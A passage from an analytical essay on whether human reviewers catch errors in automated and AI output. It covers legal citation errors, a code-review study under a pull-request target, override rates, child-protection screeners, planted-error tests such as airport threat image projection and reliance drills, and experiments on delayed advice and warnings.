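Lawyers also made citation errors before language models came into use. *Who Checks the Citations?* (2026) describes an automated checker that found several in briefs submitted to state supreme courts during that period. A researcher would need the error rate in older filings to know how many errors AI has added.

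The trend over time is also hard to interpret. Cases may have risen since 2023 because lawyers became more careless, because more of them used AI, or because judges and opponents learned to look for false citations. The trend may have reversed recently. *Scholar Warns AI Pitfalls Can Go Beyond Hallucinations* (Keckley, 2026) reports new research in which the number of cases worldwide fell in both the second and third quarters of 2026. Sanctions could have caused this fall, but so could better tools or judges growing tired of writing about the problem.

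The Fifth Circuit proposed requiring lawyers to certify either that they had not used generative AI or that a human had checked its text, but later declined to adopt the rule. UNC Law Library reports that in May 2026 Florida's Supreme Court amended its rules to require filings to include a verification that their citations exist and are accurate. Lawyers can sign such statements as carelessly as they sign briefs, though they may worry more about signing a specific falsehood than about failing in a general duty. Checking random samples of filings from before and after Florida's change would be a useful test of its effect.

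### Code review under a productivity target

Software companies keep records of review that courts lack. When a programmer wants to change shared code, they submit a pull request, which a colleague usually reads before anyone merges it into the main program. The system logs who approved each change and any comments they made. AI tools now write many of these changes, so reviewers are approving machine output under their own names.

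*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers at a company that makes customer-support software, using records from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the chief technology officer set a target of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. By April 2026, developers were submitting 2.09 times as many pull requests as in early 2025, and the company labelled about 90% of them as AI-authored.

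| Measure | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer each month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Share that at least one human reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Share with a human-written review comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| Share with an automated review | about 19% | about 84% |
| Share merged | 91% | 85% |
| Median size in lines | 35 | 61 |

The number of pull requests at the company rose to 3.1 times its earlier level, partly because more developers were submitting them, while the number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times its earlier level. Each reviewer's load therefore roughly doubled.

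For every 100 pull requests in early 2025, there were about 310 in 2026. The number that a human reviewer commented on rose from about 39 to 65, the number that people approved without comment rose from about 50 to 150, and the number that no human reviewed rose from 11 to almost 100. These figures are rough because they combine published shares and volumes that may not cover exactly the same months.

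They fit another of He's findings, that the median reviewer wrote comments on about three reviews a month throughout. Reviewers seem to have kept doing about as much careful reviewing as before and approved much of the rest with little scrutiny, as one would expect of people with a fixed number of hours. That looks more like a shortage of time than growing trust in AI.

A silent approval is also ambiguous, because an experienced reviewer may read a simple change closely and have nothing to say. The same study gives some evidence that reviewers did engage with AI-authored work. After the target was set, pull requests with the AI label received about 9% more human comments than other pull requests by the same author in the same month, adjusted for size. They also took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merging.

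He and colleagues found no sign that quality had collapsed. The share of changes that developers later reversed stayed about the same, and soon after an AI-authored change, authors were no more likely to submit a bug fix than a new feature. But these are weak tests of whether reviewers missed errors. Someone has to notice a fault before reversing the change that caused it, and people were reading less of the code. A flaw that makes the program harder to maintain may not show up for years. The researchers acknowledge these limits and claim only to have evidence against a sudden drop.

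The study describes the merge rate as essentially flat, which is fair for a company that was processing three times as much work. But the rate fell from 91% to 85%, so the share of pull requests that nobody merged rose from 9% to 15%. Unmerged requests are the closest thing in this study to overrides, and by that measure overrides became considerably more common. Reviewers may have been rejecting more bad code, but developers may also have been abandoning more of their own experiments, since AI had made them easier to start.

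The study is more informative about workload than about accountability. Reviewers' names went on their approvals, but He and colleagues do not describe any penalty for approving faulty code. Management had publicly promised to raise the number of merged pull requests, and every approval helped to raise it. The pressure could be harsher at other companies. The researchers mention that the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase dismissed engineers who did not adopt AI tools, and a reviewer who had seen that happen might hesitate to reject a colleague's AI-written code.

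One company cannot represent the industry, and this one had unlimited AI budgets and many new projects. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 224 organisations that develop AI or have notable AI projects. About 80% of their ordinary pull requests had at least one formal review by a human other than the author. The rate for AI pull requests was typically about 8 percentage points lower, but this gap disappeared when the analysis was weighted by contributor. A few prolific contributors may therefore explain the gap, and reviewers may treat AI code much like other code.

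Evidence from other studies of public code is mixed. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most pull requests written by a person with AI were closed without an explicit review, and that those from developers with little stake in the code went through faster than those from core members. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that people merged AI agents' pull requests faster than human ones on average, but pull requests from four of the five agents received more comments. It suggests that agents' changes may be narrower and so quicker to assess. Fast approval alone therefore does not show that reviewers skipped checking.

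### What an override rate can show

Many organisations measure human oversight by how often reviewers depart from the automated output. A very low rate can mean that reviewers are rubber-stamping, or that the system is very good and careful reviewers seldom find anything to change. The rate depends on how often the system is wrong, how many of its errors the reviewer rejects, and how many correct outputs she rejects by mistake.

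The next table also uses invented figures for the insurance reviewer and her 400 claims a day. In each row she overrides 12 claims, or 3%.

| Situation | Wrong outputs | Share of wrong outputs she overrides | Share of correct outputs she overrides | Wrong outputs approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She finds every error | 12 | 100% | 0% | 0 |
| She overrides claims at random | 12 | 3% | 3% | 11.6 |
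| The program is much worse and she spots a fifth of its errors | 60 | 20% | 0% | 48 |
| The program is excellent and she is too suspicious | 2 | 100% | 2.5% | 0 |

A manager who saw only the 3% override rate could not tell these situations apart. Setting a target for the rate would make things worse, because the situation in the second row is the easiest way to meet it. A high rate is no more reassuring, since Angelova and colleagues found that bail judges' overrides were mostly no better than random.

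Knowing the system's error rate helps a little. If the program is wrong on 3% of claims and the reviewer overrides 1%, she must have approved errors on at least 2% of all claims, or eight a day. But this does not prove automation bias, because she may have lacked the time or knowledge to spot the errors, or spotted them and thought an override too risky to defend.

The most useful measure compares how often reviewers override wrong outputs with how often they override correct ones. The difference is 100 percentage points in the first row and zero in the second. The larger it is, the better reviewers are at telling wrong outputs from correct ones. If it is small, their approval adds little, whatever the reason.

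To attribute mistakes to the automation, a researcher also needs a record of how people do on the same cases without it. Skitka's flight experiments had such a record, but hardly any workplace does. If people make the same mistakes unaided, the cases are simply hard. Testing whether accountability helps would mean taking the same measurements with and without accountability.

All of this requires knowing which outputs were wrong without relying on the reviewers' decisions, but in most organisations the reviewer's decision is the only judgment recorded.

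### Screeners who corrected wrong scores

A computer fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, provided that information. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, studied workers who answer a child-protection hotline and decide which reports the county should investigate. Since August 2016, these workers have had a tool that uses public records to score the risk to the children in each report from 1 to 20.

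The workers were responsible for the decision, but the rules made one kind of override harder. If the tool gave any child on the report a score of 18 or more for the risk of removal from home, it labelled the case a mandatory investigation. A worker needed a supervisor's approval to decline to investigate, but not to follow the label. A similar rule led forecasters to adjust less, so one might expect these workers to have followed almost every label.

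The reviewers sent 66% of the cases that the tool labelled mandatory for investigation, so about a third of the time they and a supervisor agreed to override it. They still seem to have taken the tool into account. Before its introduction, they investigated 58% of the cases that would have qualified for the label, and afterwards they investigated 71%. The county kept investigating about 45% of all reports, probably because it didn't have the staff for more.

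Because of a fault, the system sometimes read entries in the public records as zero when it calculated a score. De-Arteaga and colleagues later recalculated the scores, which showed which ones had been wrong. Workers investigated 57% of cases in which the mandatory label was a mistake. The 66% rate for all mandatory labels includes these cases, so the rate for correct labels must be higher. Workers were therefore more likely to override wrong labels than right ones, although the screen did not show which were wrong.

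The workers were better still at noticing when a score was too low. Among cases with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of those that should have scored higher, compared with around 30% of the rest. They investigated cases that should have had the mandatory label about as often no matter how low the displayed score was. This is strong evidence against omission errors, because the workers found serious cases that the tool had failed to flag.

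Social workers' later findings support these choices. The county offered services to the family in more than half of the underestimated cases it investigated, compared with 15% of the other investigated cases in the same range of scores. This shows that the workers were responding to something real about the families, not just guessing what the software would have said without the fault.

The 57% is not a rate of commission errors, because a label is "wrong" here if it differs from the score the tool should have shown, and that score is itself only a prediction. A case that should have scored 17 instead of 18 may still have deserved an investigation. The fault usually changed scores only slightly. When scores were too high, workers showed clear signs of correcting the tool only in the top range.

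Some of the differences between the displayed and recalculated scores arose because information about a family had changed since the call, for instance when the county revised its view of which adult was the suspected abuser. In those cases the displayed score had fairly reflected the records at the time. The researchers think these changes mattered much less than the fault did.

This is the best field evidence that people who answer for their decisions can catch a system's errors, but it does little to show whether accountability was the reason. Every worker had the same duty, and the study does not report caseloads, time per call or penalties for bad decisions. De-Arteaga and colleagues point to other explanations. The workers had heard the call themselves, and they had the time and access to check the original records, which were correct even when the score was not. They therefore had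 evidence independent of the computer, whereas a code reviewer sees only the finished change.

The workers had also learned to judge a family's records without a score before the tool arrived. De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether people hired afterwards would do as well. Their data end in December 2017, when the tool had been in use for only 16 months.

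## Audits and planted errors as a way to hold reviewers to account

The fault in Allegheny County gave researchers a set of outputs they knew to be wrong, so they could see how workers handled them. An employer can create such a set deliberately by planting errors in its reviewers' ordinary work. Without known errors, a manager who wants to hold reviewers to account has little to ask them about.

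A signature shows who approved an output and when, but not whether that person opened the file. If the output is correct, a careless approval looks the same as a careful one. The insurance reviewer's program is usually right, so her manager will rarely have a reason to question an approval, and she may stop expecting to answer for any of them. A log of the files she opened is better evidence, but she may have opened them without absorbing their contents.

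### How planted errors work

The idea is older than AI. Schwaninger and Wales trace its basic principles to before airport screening, citing Broadbent's 1964 discussion of how to make radar monitors and industrial inspectors more efficient.

An insurance company that wanted to plant errors would first choose a rate. Airports that project false threats into luggage scans usually do so for 1% to 4% of bags. At 3%, the insurance reviewer would see 12 planted errors among her 400 claims a day, in addition to about 12 real ones. She would then find an error in roughly one of every 17 full checks instead of one of every 33, which might reduce the tendency to overlook rare errors.

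Next, the company has to create the errors. It can change the program's decision on a real claim that experienced assessors have already settled, or invent a claim. The errors should vary in difficulty. Beck's online workers were far better at catching wrong digits than errors of interpretation, so a reviewer tested only on wrong digits would look much better at catching errors than she is.

The system then records whether the reviewer rejects each planted error. If she approves one, the system has to stop the decision before it reaches a claimant. It shows her what she missed while she can still look at the file. If the file contains a real claim, she then decides it.

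A reviewer's catch rate on planted errors depends on her time, knowledge and willingness to overrule the program, as well as her effort. If she has time for 80 full checks a day and chooses them at random, she will catch about 20% of planted errors however conscientious she is, so a company that wants her to catch 60% would have to lower her quota.

Auditors can also use planted errors to estimate how many real errors get through. Suppose reviewers catch 20% of the planted errors in a month, along with 50 of the program's own mistakes. If the real mistakes are about as hard to spot as the planted ones, those 50 are about 20% of the total. The program therefore made about 250 mistakes, and reviewers approved about 200 of them.

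The company should also insert some outputs that it knows to be correct. A reviewer who rejected every second output without reading it would catch about half of the planted errors, and the company could detect this only by seeing that she had also rejected about half of the correct outputs.

### What 20 planted errors can show

Suppose a reviewer catches 14 of 20 planted errors, or 70%. She might have scored differently on another 20 errors of the same difficulty just by luck. The table shows a 95% confidence interval for her true catch rate, and how it narrows if she keeps catching 70% as the number of planted errors grows.

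| Planted errors | Caught | Plausible range for her true catch rate |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 14 | 48% to 85% |
| 100 | 70 | 60% to 78% |
| 400 | 280 | 65% to 74% |

A company that tests a reviewer with 20 planted errors may be unable to tell whether she misses half of all errors or only about one in seven. If it retrained everyone who caught fewer than 12 of the 20, a reviewer who catches 70% of errors on average would have an 11% chance of being retrained unnecessarily, and one who catches 50% would have a 25% chance of passing. With 100 planted errors and the same 60% pass mark, those chances fall to about 1% and 3%.

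At 12 planted errors a day, the reviewer would encounter 100 in less than two weeks. At one a day, that would take about five months, and she might have changed how she works by then.

### False threats in luggage scans

Airports have used planted errors on a large scale. In threat image projection, the X-ray machine adds a stored picture of a bomb, gun or knife to the scan of a passenger's bag. A screener who suspects a threat presses a button and learns immediately whether the item was planted. If it was, the screener examines the bag again without it. European Union rules require extra training for screeners whose score falls below a minimum, and some airports reward or penalise screeners according to their scores.

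In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025) analysed about 1.2 million projected images that 728 screeners at a European airport saw over four years. They wanted to know how many images it takes to tell good screeners from weaker ones. They randomly split each screener's results in half and measured how well the two scores agreed. From this they calculated reliability, the share of the variation between screeners' scores that reflects real differences in performance rather than chance.

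Reliability reached 0.7 after an average of 125 images per screener, 0.8 after 214 and 0.9 after 481. The researchers recommend at least 0.8 if the score has consequences for an individual, such as compulsory retraining. They found that a standard formula predicted reliability well. If a test has reliability r, a test k times as long has a reliability of kr / (1 + (k − 1)r). A 20-image test is 0.16 times as long as a 125-image one, so its reliability would be about 0.27, and chance would account for nearly three-quarters of the variation in screeners' scores.

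Scores are also of little use if the planted threats are too easy to spot. *Using threat image projection data for assessing individual screener performance* (Hofer and Schwaninger, 2005) compared 333 cabin-bag screeners' scores on even and odd days. Even with seven months of data, the correlation was only 0.33, probably because nearly all the screeners caught nearly all the threats. With a harder set of images for checked luggage, the correlation was 0.70 after one month.

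Screeners' scores on projected images could be reliable without measuring how well they catch real items, so Buser and colleagues compared the scores with almost 1,200 covert tests, in which people tried to smuggle real prohibited items past the screeners. Screeners caught 79% of these items. For screeners who scored one standard deviation higher on projected images, the odds of catching a real item were nearly 50% higher, enough to raise a 79% chance to about 85%. The complexity of the test mattered more, as the odds of catching an item in the most complex tests were about an eighth of the odds in the simplest.

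These results show that planted errors can identify weaker screeners, but not that they improve anyone's performance. Every screener in the study saw projected images and knew that the system was monitoring them, so there was no group to compare them with. The average score rose over the four years, but the screeners may have grown familiar with the images, since the airport had to replace only a small share of them each year. Maguire and Dunn made improvement a central question in a US test plan for screening checked luggage, but the plan doesn't include any results.

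### Spotting the test

Reviewers who learn to recognise planted errors can score well without getting better at finding real ones. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (2022), 51 professional screeners rated 600 projected images. They judged that 34% contained a visible flaw or an implausible situation, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. The figure was 65% for loose items in trays and 8% for bags.

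The screeners had an hour's training on which flaws to look for and rated the images without time pressure, so they probably notice fewer flaws at work. But even a few recognisable images could do harm if screeners start looking for signs of a test instead of weapons. Buser and colleagues mention the further risk that a screener may assume a bag is safe once the system indicates it contains no projected image. They recommend frequent covert tests, partly so that screeners keep expecting real threats.

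An insurance company could reduce the problem by having experienced assessors check each planted claim for giveaways before using it. Hofer and Schwaninger's checked-luggage system allowed similar checks because it showed complete bag images prepared in advance. The company would also have to keep replacing old errors, and reviewers would still talk to each other.

### Reliance drills for people who use AI

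*Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (Hunter, Moulange and colleagues, 2024) proposes testing users of AI systems with planted errors. In a reliance drill, an organisation secretly makes an AI's advice worse to see whether people follow it on a problem they would have solved better themselves. The researchers compare the drills to the fake scam emails that companies send their staff.

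To run a drill, the organisation chooses a mistake that is serious but not obvious and assesses the risks. Afterwards, it checks for harm and helps those who failed, first with a warning and then with a course if necessary. Hunter and colleagues would let some doctors suspend drills during emergencies, and would run drills in nuclear command only during training.

Their main example is a doctor who uses AI to draft emails to patients, with a deliberate medical mistake planted in about one draft in a thousand. At that rate, a doctor who sends 40 drafts a day would see one planted mistake every 25 working days and would need more than two years to see 20. A hospital system with 500 such doctors would collect 20 results a day. It could learn how often its doctors as a group miss mistakes, but very little about any one doctor.

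Hunter and colleagues have not tested drills, but they outline a trial in which about 150 medical students would answer difficult multiple-choice questions. One group would work alone, another would have AI advice, and a third would have the same advice plus one or two deliberately wrong answers, followed by feedback. An optional fourth group would see the wrong answers without feedback, to show whether the feedback matters. The students would not have to justify their answers, so the trial would test drills more as training than as accountability.

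The effect of planting errors is hard to predict because the Berlin experiments and Beck's annotation experiment produced conflicting evidence on whether seeing an aid fail makes people more careful.

### Playing safe under surveillance

Hunter and colleagues warn that drills could make employees anxious about being tricked at any moment. Employees could also become too suspicious of good advice or switch to AI tools that their employer does not monitor. They offer no evidence on how common these reactions are, but recommend discussing each drill with the people involved.

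How an organisation scores people could also push them towards defensive decisions. The cabin-bag score counts only how many projected threats a screener catches, so flagging more bags can only help it. Hofer and Schwaninger estimated that some screeners raised the alarm on almost no ordinary bags and others on up to 19% of them. Some of those alarms were justified, but the wide range suggests that screeners differ in how readily they raise the alarm as well as in how well they spot threats. An insurance reviewer who loses a bonus for approving planted errors, but loses nothing for rejecting good outputs, would have a similar reason to reject on a weak suspicion.

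Airports can count false alarms properly when they control the whole image. Half of the images that Hofer and Schwaninger's checked-luggage system inserted showed harmless bags, so the system recorded both missed threats and false alarms.

### Random audits and written reasons

In a random audit, an experienced assessor rechecks a sample of finished decisions. Reviewers can't tell in advance which claims will be audited, because the auditor chooses them afterwards, and the program's errors are real rather than planted. However, an audit needs a large sample to find enough of these errors. If the program is wrong 3% of the time, a sample of 20 claims has only a 46% chance of containing any wrong output. To find 20 wrong outputs, an auditor would have to recheck about 667 claims, which would take 67 hours at six minutes each.

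An audit is therefore a poor way to measure one reviewer's catch rate, but a good way to estimate the program's error rate and to ask reviewers how they reached their decisions. An auditor who has just read a file can ask what the reviewer compared with the repair bill, and it is harder to answer that question with a stock phrase than to fill in a form with one.

Audits also take time from reviewing. If a company has 20 reviewers and audits 20 claims from each of them every month, the rechecking alone takes 40 hours. In that time, reviewers could fully check 400 new claims, about 12 of which would have wrong outputs. The audits are worth the time only if they improve the reviewers' other work enough to catch more than 12 additional wrong outputs a month.

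There is little evidence that audits improve reviewers' performance. Airports' covert tests are a kind of audit. The airport in Buser's study discussed the results with its screeners, but the researchers used the tests to validate the scores and did not measure whether the tests improved later performance. In Hoffmann's experiments, people who knew they would have to explain a random sample of their estimates were no more accurate than people who did not.

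Writing reasons also takes time away from reviewing, and requiring them only for overrides can discourage people from overriding the output. A company could instead ask for reasons on 20 random claims a day, whether approved or rejected, which would take less than seven minutes at 20 seconds each. It could also require reviewers to include a fact that appears only in the file, such as the date on the repair bill.

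Planted errors can test the written reasons that reviewers give. If a planted repair bill does not match the photographs and the reviewer writes that the documents agree, the company knows that she did not compare them properly. It could then find out how often its reviewers' written reasons reflect a proper check.

### Deciding before seeing the AI's answer

Other remedies change how people receive advice without requiring anyone to answer for a decision. One is cognitive forcing, which makes people think about a problem before they can see or accept the AI's answer. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested several versions in a nutrition task, including one in which people saw the AI's help only if they asked for it. Taken together, these designs led people to follow wrong advice less often than when they saw the advice and an explanation immediately.

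Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* that Buçinca's team pooled the results of the different designs, so it is hard to tell how well asking for help worked by itself. They also cite a 2024 study by Papenkordt in which people who asked for explanations rejected good advice less often but followed bad advice just as often.

Kokje's participants decided whether two photographs showed the same man, with help from an AI that was right 92.5% of the time. In the first of three online experiments, 80 people saw the AI's answer automatically for half of the pairs and only if they asked for the rest. They asked for it on only 27% of those remaining pairs. Having to ask made them slightly less accurate when the AI was right and did not clearly make them more accurate when it was wrong.

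In the last experiment, 86 people gave an answer first and saw the AI's answer only if it differed from theirs. They got 93.2% of pairs right overall, compared with about 92.3% when the advice was always visible, and the difference was not significant.

Counting every pair in the article's last experiment, people with delayed advice ended up agreeing with the AI on 38% of the pairs it got wrong, compared with 28% when they always saw its answer. They rejected its answer on 4.3% of the pairs it got right, compared with 6.0%. These results go against the article's conclusion that delaying advice can reduce overreliance at the cost of more rejected good advice. The article's favourable figure for wrong advice leaves out pairs on which people had made the same mistake as the AI and therefore never saw its answer.

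The design explains this pattern. There are only two possible answers, so when a person and the AI disagree, exactly one of them is right. Seeing the AI's answer can then only help the person if the AI is right and only mislead them if it is wrong. On the pairs that the AI got wrong, 26% of people's first answers were wrong, and seeing the AI's contrary answer raised that to 38%.

Face matching takes seconds, but reviewing a claim takes minutes. If the insurance reviewer had to decide every claim herself before seeing the program's decision, a day's work would take her 40 hours, and her employer would lose most of the time savings it bought the program for.

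### Warnings about AI error

A warning takes almost no effort to give. Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, asked people to classify pictures of tissue by whether dark or light cells were more common, and to say whether an imaginary patient was ill. A simulated AI gave wrong advice on ten of the 60 pictures, all of the same kind.

In the first experiment, with 175 students, those who had read that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong made errors on 13% of the pictures where its advice was wrong. The rate was 20% for those who had read that 80% of the recommendations were correct, and 29% for those told nothing about the AI's accuracy. The difference between the first two groups was not significant, although the abstract emphasises the benefit of mentioning errors instead of accuracy. The only clear difference was between the group warned about errors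 and the group told nothing, and it appeared only in the second half of the work with the AI.

The other two experiments used a general warning that AI can make mistakes. The table compares error rates while people had the AI's advice and includes those from Kokje's last experiment. The Kokje figures and some of the Vicente and Matute figures are calculated from published averages.

| Experiment | What people received | Errors when the AI was wrong | Errors when the AI was right |
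|---|---|---|---|
| Kokje and colleagues | Advice always visible | 28% | 6.0% |
| Kokje and colleagues | Advice only after disagreement | 38% | 4.3% |
| Vicente and Matute, first | No information about accuracy | 29% | Under 2% |
| Vicente and Matute, first | "20% wrong" | 13% | Under 2% |
| Vicente and Matute, second | No warning | 30% | Under 2% |
| Vicente and Matute, second | General warning | 17% | Under 2% |
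| Vicente and Matute, third | No warning | 35% | Under 2% |
| Vicente and Matute, third | General warning | 32% | Under 2% |

The warnings did not visibly make people reject more good advice, so they would be attractive if they worked reliably. But when the third experiment repeated the second with 243 people, the general warning made no significant difference while participants had the AI. People who worked without AI made errors on only 4% of the same pictures, so even those who had read the warning followed a lot of advice they could have seen was wrong.

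The warning may have helped after the researchers switched the AI off. People who had read it then made errors on 15% of the pictures of that kind, compared with 24% for those who had used the AI without the warning and 6% for those who had never used the AI. Vicente and Matute interpret this as protection against learning the AI's mistakes. But the difference between the two groups that had used the AI was not significant, so the evidence for this is weak.

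All of these people could see the right answer by comparing two colours, and the online sessions lasted about 14 minutes. A warning gives a claims reviewer no extra time or knowledge, and she would probably stop noticing it after a few weeks. In Kupfer's hiring experiment, where the evidence was harder to find, a warning did not improve people's choices.
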